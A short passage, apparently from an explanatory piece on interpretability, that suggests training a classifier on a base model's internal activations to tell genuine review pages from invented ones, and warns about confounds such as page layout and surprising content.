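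If the base model's internal activity is accessible, the author could train a classifier on that activity to distinguish genuine reviews from invented ones, then apply it to the 2041 page. The training examples would need to include genuine and invented pages in the same layout, or the classifier might learn to detect the layout, as Devbunova's did. They should also include genuine articles about surprising events. Otherwise, the classifier might label the page as invented just because the treaty is surprising.
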